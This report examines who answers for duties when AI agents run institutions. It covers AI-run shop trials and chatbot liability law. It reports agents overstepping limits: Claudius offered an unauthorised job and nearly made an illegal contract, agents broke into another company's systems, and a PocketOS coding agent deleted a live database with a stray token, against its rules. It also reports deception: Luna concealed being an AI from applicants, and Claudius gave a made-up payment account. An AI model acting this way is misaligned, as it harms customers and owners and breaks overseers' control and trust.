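# Corporate governance of institutions run by AI with few people in daily operations

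## What is an automated institution, and what does it mean for one to answer for its duties?

An automated institution is a company or public body in which software carries out the ordinary operations, while people set its aims, hold its offices or handle exceptions. It still owes money to creditors, services to customers and reports to regulators. Many lawyers and business advisers think automation changes who carries out a duty but not who is responsible for it.

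Suppose an insurer has ten human staff, a board of directors, and AI agents that make 200,000 claims decisions a day. It must pay every valid claim within 30 days. A customer's kitchen floods and she files a valid claim, but an agent misreads an exclusion in her policy and refuses it, so the insurer still hasn't paid her by day 31.

### The terms, applied to one unpaid claim

Execution means carrying out a task or decision. Here a software agent did all of it, from reading the file to making the decision and sending the letter. The obligation was to pay a valid claim within 30 days. Obligations can come from a law, a contract, a licence or a promise, and this one probably has more than one source. Responsibility means being the party that owes the obligation. The insurer sold the policy, so it is responsible, regardless of who or what read the file. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be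 punished after an obligation is broken. Here the insurer would have to pay the claim, and perhaps interest or a fine.

Accountability is the hardest of these terms to distinguish from related ones, and French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent for it, according to the public administration scholar Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Bovens regards an account given without possible consequences as only the non-committal provision of information. The insurer would be transparent if it published a log of all 200,000 daily decisions, but it would be accountable only if a particular body could question it about the log and act on the answers.

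In practice, these terms do not always apply together. If the customer gives up after the refusal, the insurer has still broken its obligation and is responsible for that, but it never accounts to anyone. If it settles with her quietly, it meets a liability with hardly any accountability. If a regulator asks on day 20 why the agents refuse so many flood claims, the insurer has to explain itself before it has missed any deadline.

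The claim under examination is that automation changes how an institution's work is carried out but not who is responsible for it. People often state this more broadly. The World Economic Forum (2026) told boards that "accountability is non-transferable" and that an institution can outsource its infrastructure but not its liability. IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely on Automation as a Legal Defence* describes an Australian white paper with a similar view, which says that AI agents create no new legal entity, organisations remain responsible for what their systems do, and directors keep their duties of care and diligence. The white paper also says that Australian courts have not yet tested liability for what agents do.

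The broad versions combine things that can fail separately. For example, the insurer might remain legally responsible even though nobody inside it can explain the refusal, or it might be liable for more than it can pay.

### How a company holds a duty

The insurer can owe the customer money because it is a legal person, an entity that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. *The Corporation Is a Person*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, finds this idea in the English Rolls of Parliament of 1444, which described the master and brethren of a hospital as "persones" able to buy land. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the modern authority, the 1897 case of Salomon v Salomon, in which the House of Lords ruled that once a company is registered, the law treats it as a separate person from its owners.

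This separateness is the main reason the claim is plausible. The customer's contract is with the insurer, not with a particular claims handler. When a handler resigns, retires or dies, the insurer still owes the same money on the same date. As far as the customer's contract is concerned, replacing the last handler with software looks like another change of staff.

Shareholders own the company and normally elect its board, which sets direction and appoints officers, such as a chief executive, to run the business. Shareholders have limited liability, meaning that they normally lose only what they put in, even if the company owes more. Directors and officers generally owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act with care and loyalty. Because they owe this duty to the company, the customer with the flooded kitchen can sue the insurer for her money but ordinarily has no claim of her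 own against a director for supervising the software carelessly.

The law professor Watson, in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, traces the board's role to 1657, when the English East India Company charged its board with serving the company's permanent capital fund instead of following shareholders' instructions. Watson argues that boards have been so tightly constrained ever since that replacing them with AI would be an incremental change. But every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person (a human being), as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out. According to the same paper, the limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form of business, is a surer route to a company without managers.

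A company acts through agents. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and rules of attribution treat the agent's act as the principal's own. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. They note that OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

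Calling a program an "agent" doesn't settle whether the law of agency applies to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that neither a principal nor an agent in law needs to be a human being, but its reasoning relies on corporations, which are already legal persons, whereas the insurer's software is not.

Automation also changes who has control inside the company, which the simple claim leaves out. *When Execution Is No Longer Human* (Dong, 2026) starts from the familiar gap between formal authority (who has the right to decide) and execution power (who makes things happen). Dong argues that AI agents add a third kind of power, held by whoever sets the agents' standing instructions, their access to tools and the thresholds at which they must ask a person. At the insurer, the employee who chooses the sum above which an agent must refer a claim may shape more outcomes than any director. The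 insurer is still responsible to the customer, but control over whether it meets that responsibility has shifted.

### Degrees of automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. Four degrees of automation are enough for an institution.

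| Degree | What software does at the insurer | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Marks a claim as probably valid | Decide and pay |
| Software acts and a person approves | Prepares each payment or refusal | Approve each one |
| Software acts and people handle exceptions | Pays and refuses claims by itself | Take the disputed, very large or strange cases |
| Software also manages | Also sets budgets, claims rules and the limits on other agents | Hold office or own shares, and perhaps intervene |

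The term "automated institution" covers the last two rows, which are the focus from here on. The insurer belongs in the exceptions row because if its ten staff had to approve everything, each would face 20,000 decisions a day. Real institutions will rarely fit one row in everything they do. For example, an insurer could let software settle windscreen claims alone but involve a person in every death claim.

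The best-known scale for AI agents is finer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is consulted only in specified risky situations, so this level is closer to handling exceptions than to signing off every action. An observer can only monitor the agent.

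Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system. That is sensible for describing software, but it means the scale does not measure human involvement. If a supervising agent at the insurer approves the claims agents' risky payments, the arrangement has an approver but involves no person. The word "approver" on a governance chart therefore does not show whether a person fills that role.

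Their main argument, which bears more directly on responsibility, is that autonomy is a design decision separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be made to consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. The insurer chose not to have a person review every refusal. It could have done so with the same software, although it would have needed far more staff or far fewer customers.

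### From automated management to the personless corporation

People have asked whether machines could manage companies for nearly as long as businesses have used computers. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) discussed how organisations would divide work between people and computers, and predicted that the choice would depend less and less on technical feasibility and more on economic and other consequences. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, looked ahead to 1985 in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Simon thought people would keep an advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, stresses that Simon did not simply forecast that machines would replace people.

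*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a story by Meir Dan-Cohen, a law professor at Berkeley, about how full automation would affect a company's legal position. Rupert Personless and some partners incorporate a business that makes small widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take over. Then Personless Corporation buys back all its own stock, dismisses every employee and hands management to computers, leaving it with neither owners nor staff. Dan-Cohen concluded that full automation had little effect on the widgets, "nor did it alter the legal status of Personless in any important way." The company could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it still had to perform its contractual obligations.

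Dan-Cohen's story dates from 1986. Romanova (2025), in the dissertation preprint *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, places the idea in 1970, which is almost certainly a slip. The only work by Dan-Cohen that Romanova cites is a 2016 reprint of his book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. The University of California Press published the original in 1986, according to the book details in Shiner's *Meir Dan-Cohen Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, and Reyes cites the story to pages 46 to 51 of that edition. Dan-Cohen received his first law degree only in 1974, according to *Meir Dan-Cohen*, his professional profile on Justia.

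Dan-Cohen was mainly interested in corporate rights. He thought "person" was a misleading picture of a large organisation and proposed "intelligent machine" instead. For duties, his story is the purest form of the claim about automation, because the duty to perform the contract remains even when every human being is gone. But the story assumes that the computers work. Romanova notes that his argument depended on a successful transition to automated decisions. Personless Corporation makes its widgets and gives to local charities, and no one in the story has to investigate a missed payment. The story is decent evidence that a legal person can, as a concept, have a duty with no people inside it. It doesn't help with the flooded kitchen, where somebody has to explain a failure and put it right.

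A 1988 review essay, *In the Belly of the Beast*, called the personless corporation "mythical" and complained that Dan-Cohen had failed to describe the continuum between his extremes, where all other organisations lie. Reyes replies that blockchains (shared digital ledgers that can run programs) and machine learning now make nearly real versions possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that where law has extended personhood to corporations, legal responsibility "ultimately remains tethered to identifiable humans." If that is right, a personless corporation lacks the people company law has always relied on to bear responsibility. Nobody had to write that requirement down while every company had people in it.

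Later scholars looked for ways to build such a company under existing law. In the 2010s Shawn Bayern argued that LLC statutes already allow an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, to give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. An autonomous system could then direct a legal entity. Lynn LoPucki extended the idea to other business forms. Laukyte (2021) points out in *The intelligent machine* that Dan-Cohen's company has only private-law rights that serve its goals, while Bayern's would also have rights under public law.

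In practice, AI had more modest roles. Romanova records that a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, and that an Abu Dhabi company's AI system, Aiden Insight, sits with its board as a non-voting observer. Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller still wrote in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, that the AI of the day was "not going to replace humans in the C-suite" (the top executives).

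That judgement quickly became outdated. AI agents now run small businesses in trials, and proposals for corporations without people reached lawmakers in 2026. A draft bill in Delaware would create a company that an AI agent manages. Argentina's proposal goes further on ownership. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes President Javier Milei as saying, "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required."

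## How well do AI systems run a business without people?

AI agents can now do most of the office work of a small shop, including finding suppliers, setting prices, hiring staff and applying for permits. But in the best-documented trials, people still signed the leases, moved the goods and stepped in when something went wrong, and the two shops that agents ran in 2026 lost money. The evidence is also narrow, because one San Francisco start-up, Andon Labs, was involved in all the real shops described here.

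### Project Vend

The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran it for about a month. Claudius was a copy of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

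Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a batch of metal cubes that Claudius bought and then priced below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

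Those mistakes cost the shop money, and others could have cost its customers money. For a time, Claudius told people to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April 2025, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused this.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, a web browser, a record of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering (*Project Vend: Phase two*, 2025). The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The improvement came only partly from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and customers had grown tired of haggling.

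Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour's management. Seymour was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

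A routine procedure helped more. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. This probably helped customers as much as it helped profit, since a shop is more likely to meet a realistic delivery date.

The same kind of agent did badly outside Anthropic's offices. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked one into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales ("not profits"). By spring 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and xAI also had machines, and the one at Anthropic was still running, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. *Anthropic's Three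 Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the company's later trials, from the fridge to a marketplace.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its first full shop, Andon Market, on 1 April 2026. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff, some after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. The Next Web says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says Claude Opus 4.8, so it is hard to attribute the results to a particular model.

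Luna forecast a profit within three months, though the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to the local news site SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot. At that pace the rest would run out around spring 2027, although opening costs probably inflated the early spending.

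The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to be profitable, friendly and easygoing. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. Mona handled these setup tasks competently.

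Mona's daily ordering was much worse. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs for the café, which had neither a stove nor an oven, and warned a barista about a 150-person event that nobody had planned.

Early press coverage of the café's finances was contradictory. In the same week of May, one headline had the agent driving the café out of business, while another was PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). That month, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. A few weeks of trading were too little to show whether the business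 was working. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

A café with so few customers would struggle under any manager, so these losses are weak evidence about AI management. Neither trial included a similar shop run by a human for comparison. Developers have also released stronger models since these shops opened.

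### The work left to people

Fortune (2026) describes the shops as having no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as a kind of chief executive, and other agents under it handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. People still did three kinds of work in every trial.

| Trial | Physical work | Legal and financial acts | Rescue from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Restocking the fridge | Acting as the wholesaler | Correcting Claudius about an employee it had invented |
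| Project Vend, second phase | Delivering goods, stacking shelves | Checking purchases before payment | Stopping an illegal contract and an unauthorised job offer |
| Andon Market | Greeting customers, restocking | Signing the lease, employing the staff | Reminding Luna of its own attendance policy |
| Andon Café | Making and serving coffee | Signing the lease, providing the budget | Dropping sandwiches when Mona had not ordered bread |

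Luna's need for people to do the physical work is weak evidence about its management, since human managers don't usually stack their own shelves either. The legal acts matter more. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' founders told an interviewer they had to sign the shop's lease themselves. The lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total, which is far more than Luna's whole budget. The landlord's security is therefore Andon Labs rather than anything Luna controls.

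Luna described its position differently in an interview with Sherwood News, saying "I own and operate Andon Market", with a board of advisers at Andon Labs who help with certain things. An early post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, refers to real employees and real consequences. But the employees work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections and bears the consequences if the business fails. An agent's description of its own role is poor evidence of who holds a duty, and a supplier who relied on Luna's description would be wrong about whom to sue.

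Accounts of the daily work also differ. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles everything from hiring and stock to pricing and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill shelves. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Another worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The staff seem to have done some of the managing themselves, which makes Luna's own contribution hard to measure.

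### Failures of skill, judgement and promise-keeping

Many of the errors were failures of skill, and the most common weakness was memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An Andon Labs employee said Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of this window, leaving the agent with no record of having placed them. Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Better record-keeping should fix much of this. For example, Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss when it had a record of what it had paid for each item.

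Other failures were failures of judgement, where the agent had the relevant facts and still chose badly. An Anthropic engineer proposed that Claudius agree a price for a large quantity of onions in advance, rather than in January. Claudius and its manager were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a person who reported shoplifting a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage.

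In both cases, a colleague who happened to be in the conversation stopped Claudius. Anthropic's staff were unusually well-informed customers who enjoyed looking for flaws. An ordinary customer would probably not know the law on onion futures, and one who stood to gain from an illegal contract would have a reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That could harm an institution with many customers. If the insurer's agents gave way to whoever argued hardest, two customers with the same flood damage in their kitchens might get different answers.

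The clearest failure to keep a promise was the sale of two mugs at Andon Market, where customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy something there in June 2026, but Luna was offline. A human employee was in the shop but was not authorised to take payment. The pair then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they eventually received were broken. During the exchange, Luna sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and sometimes did not reply.

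None of the decisions in that story was especially foolish, but the shop had no way to serve a customer when its agent was unavailable, even with an employee at the counter. A more capable model would help with the emails, though the employee would still not have permission to open the till.

Luna also failed to enforce its own rules for staff. The handbook it wrote required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal after further ones. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recorded only six of those late arrivals, according to TechFeed. In August, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and then assess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

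Headlines presented the dismissal as the first time an AI had fired a human. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded, more mildly, that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Leniency was pleasant for the worker, but enforcing a rule after ignoring it for months is unfair to anyone who relied on it not being enforced. Although Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, an ordinary employer with such patchy records might find the dismissal hard to defend.

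Luna's hiring also raised a question of honesty, because Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its reason was that disclosure would confuse candidates and deter good ones. The choice may have made commercial sense, and it would count as a success in a trial judged only on profit.

### Simulations and tests of office work

Comparing real shops is slow and expensive, so researchers also use simulations. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can run a simulated vending machine business for long periods without human help. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* lists a successor, Vending-Bench 2, which also tests business management. The main customers for this work are AI developers who want to know how well their models perform on their own.

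A simulation lets every model face the same market, which no real shop can offer, but it leaves out much of what went wrong in real shops because designers can include only the problems they think of. Few designers would have anticipated that when staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius would treat the vote as the election of a human chief executive. Anthropic cites the variety of such unexpected situations as part of its reason for running a physical shop.

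Other tests cover office work instead of whole businesses. TheAgentCompany places agents in a simulated software company, where they browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. The Remote Labor Index gives agents the kind of projects that freelancers are paid to do, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Early scores on both were low, but they came from 2024 and 2025 models and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

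The Remote Labor Index's standard is closer to a contractual obligation than profit is, because a client who commissions an animation is owed an acceptable one. But each project ends on delivery, so it doesn't test duties that run for years, such as an insurer's duties to answer complaints, keep records and pay on the due date.

### Companies with almost no staff

Companies often advertise that AI lets them operate with hardly any people, and such claims need checking against who does the work. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed Andon Labs, lists a team size of eight and the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on its page *Andon Labs*. Eight is very few people for a company with two shops and a string of vending machines, but the figure may not include the clerks and baristas, and the company's main business is selling evaluations to AI developers rather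 than running the shops.

The same page calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", but Andon Labs relied on human oversight in the shop. Its people reviewed the dismissal, and Petersson said they would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it. That seems too harsh, because the company has published its agents' embarrassing errors in some detail. But the shop draws visitors because an AI runs it, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could run an ordinary shop.

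In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering others the platform it uses to run its shops. It describes the product, Pion, as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", with access to email, telephone and banking. Pion was then a research preview with a waiting list, so this described its intended use rather than companies it was already running. If many businesses adopt it, results will become available from owners who have no stake in the experiment.

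### What a profit figure leaves out

Profit is a reasonable measure of business skill but a bad measure of whether an institution meets its obligations. The insurer in the flooded-kitchen example would look more profitable, at least for a while, if its agents refused more valid claims. Profit can also make an institution look worse for meeting its obligations. Anthropic counts Seymour Cash's extra refunds as lost revenue, but some may have gone to customers who never received what they paid for, in which case the shop owed them the money.

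Anthropic's published results cover profits, margins, discounts, refunds and best-selling products. Someone judging the shop's governance would want other measures, such as the share of paid orders that arrived on time and intact, the number of invoices the shop paid by the due date, and the time it took to answer complaints. Researchers could collect these in a trial with little extra work, since the agents already use email, chat and payment systems that keep records.

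Andon Labs comes closer with its safety monitoring, which checks for deception, scams against customers and inappropriate emails as well as capability. But a business can fail its customers without any such misconduct, as happened with the two doctors and their mugs.

Staff are also less likely to catch mistakes in a larger business. At a café with ten customers a day, a barista notices that the bread has not come and changes the menu. If the insurer got one in a thousand of its 200,000 daily decisions wrong, it would make 200 mistakes a day, and many of the people affected would never talk to a member of staff.

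The trials also don't address the hardest question about responsibility, which is who would answer for harm if no solvent company stood behind the agent. Every agent in the trials had such a company behind it, with human founders. InternetUA reports that an associate professor at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Whoever was to blame, the customer could at least pursue Andon Labs, which signed the lease and has employees who can respond to a complaint.

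## Why does a duty stay with the institution when software performs it?

The café customer with food poisoning could sue Andon Labs, but she would need a legal basis for holding a company responsible for what its software did. The law offers several, some much stronger than others. An institution that breaks a promise can hardly ever avoid liability by blaming its software. One that injures a stranger may avoid liability if it took reasonable care, and one accused of a crime may avoid conviction if nobody there knew what the software was doing.

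### Promises that software makes or breaks

The flooded kitchen is the easy case. The customer has to show that she had a policy, that it covered the flood and that no money came within 30 days. She doesn't have to show who refused her or that anyone was careless, because the insurer promised to pay, not just to handle her claim carefully. The insurer is therefore liable even though the agent's misreading caused the breach.

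Attribution matters more when software makes a promise. Suppose the claims agent writes to the customer offering $9,000 for the kitchen, and the insurer later decides that it owes only $6,000. If a human claims handler had written the letter, a court would look first for actual authority, meaning the power the insurer gave the handler. If the handler's limit was $5,000, the customer could still rely on apparent authority, which exists when the insurer's own conduct leads the customer to reasonably believe that the handler may make the deal. An insurer that puts someone in charge of settlement letters creates that belief, and a limit the customer never saw doesn't undo it.

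These rules fit software awkwardly because a program isn't a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A letter written by an insurer's software is therefore the insurer's own letter, and the customer is usually in the same position as if a human agent had written it.

Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every state has enacted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments apply this to programs by describing a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters anticipated programs that would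 act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), sets out more detailed rules, which bind only in countries that adopt them. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what a system does, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

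Both conditions have to hold, so the insurer can't get out of an offer merely because it didn't expect the agent to make it. If the agent offered $9,000 for a kitchen worth $6,000, the customer would have no reason to suspect a mistake and could probably hold the insurer to the offer. She couldn't hold it to an offer of $900,000, because the mistake would be obvious.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The facts below come from that decision.

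Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after the trip.

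Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and did not pay.

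Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase, but many later accounts, including a press report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), treat it as the airline's own. Air Canada's actual argument was in one way more extreme, since it would also have freed the airline from answering for its human staff.

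Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was only a part of the website and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

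The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Moffatt was probably owed slightly more, because two additions in the decision are each wrong by C$10 in the airline's favour. The correct sum for damages is C$670.88.

The ruling is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in an email discussion among law academics (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so nobody argued seriously that the chatbot was too unpredictable to control. The decision is good evidence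 that a company is responsible for what its software tells customers, but it is much less useful for deciding who is responsible when an agent harms someone who never dealt with the company.

### Harm to people outside the contract

If a human employee had been careless, Moffatt would have had another basis for a claim. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't careless itself. This requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and strictly speaking a program can't commit one because it owes nobody a duty.

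Replacing a clerk with a program may weaken an injured person's claim against the company, which is an exception to the view that automation leaves responsibility where it was. Suppose a careless clerk at an insurer sends a customer's medical file to a stranger. If the customer proves that the clerk was careless, the insurer pays. If an AI agent sends the file, she may have to prove that the insurer itself was careless in choosing, testing, limiting or watching the agent.

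Courts could close the gap by treating software like an employee, but they have barely started. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Mobley v. Workday, a case about a company whose AI screens job applicants. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The alleged agent was the company, so the case extends liability to a supplier but does not settle the status of the software.

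For now, the main way to hold an institution liable for what its software does is to claim that it was negligent in deploying it. The claimant must show that the institution owed a duty of care, that it took less care than was reasonable and that this caused foreseeable harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an agent's unpredictability doesn't defeat the claim, because the harm has to be foreseeable only in kind, not in the precise way it came about. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a company that deploys one can't claim that another such incident was unforeseeable. The paper promotes its own system for controlling agents, but this argument relies on long-established cases and seems right. The claimant must still prove that the company was careless.

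Some duties stay with an institution even when it hands the work to someone competent. In many legal systems, an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace is one of them. If the employer hires a contractor to maintain a machine and a worker is injured because the contractor does it badly, the employer is still liable to the worker. The same reasoning extends easily to maintenance software. But these duties usually require that care be taken, not that nothing ever goes wrong, so a court would still have to decide what counts as bad work by a program.

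### California's AB 316 and the FTC chairman

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law changes less than this may suggest. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with the excuse, and it stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) described the bill as an attempt to codify the "obvious" and said it did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault.

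The enacted section also expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which the bill did not do when the two committees analysed it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even where it bore on those issues. Yet the Assembly's judiciary committee had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. A company can't now defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it, which may work just as well in a negligence case.

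Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position without relying on a new statute. He explained it at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports his view that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

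Brinsa describes an exception to that last point, an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a test environment and hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database, all in about nine seconds. In doing so, the agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

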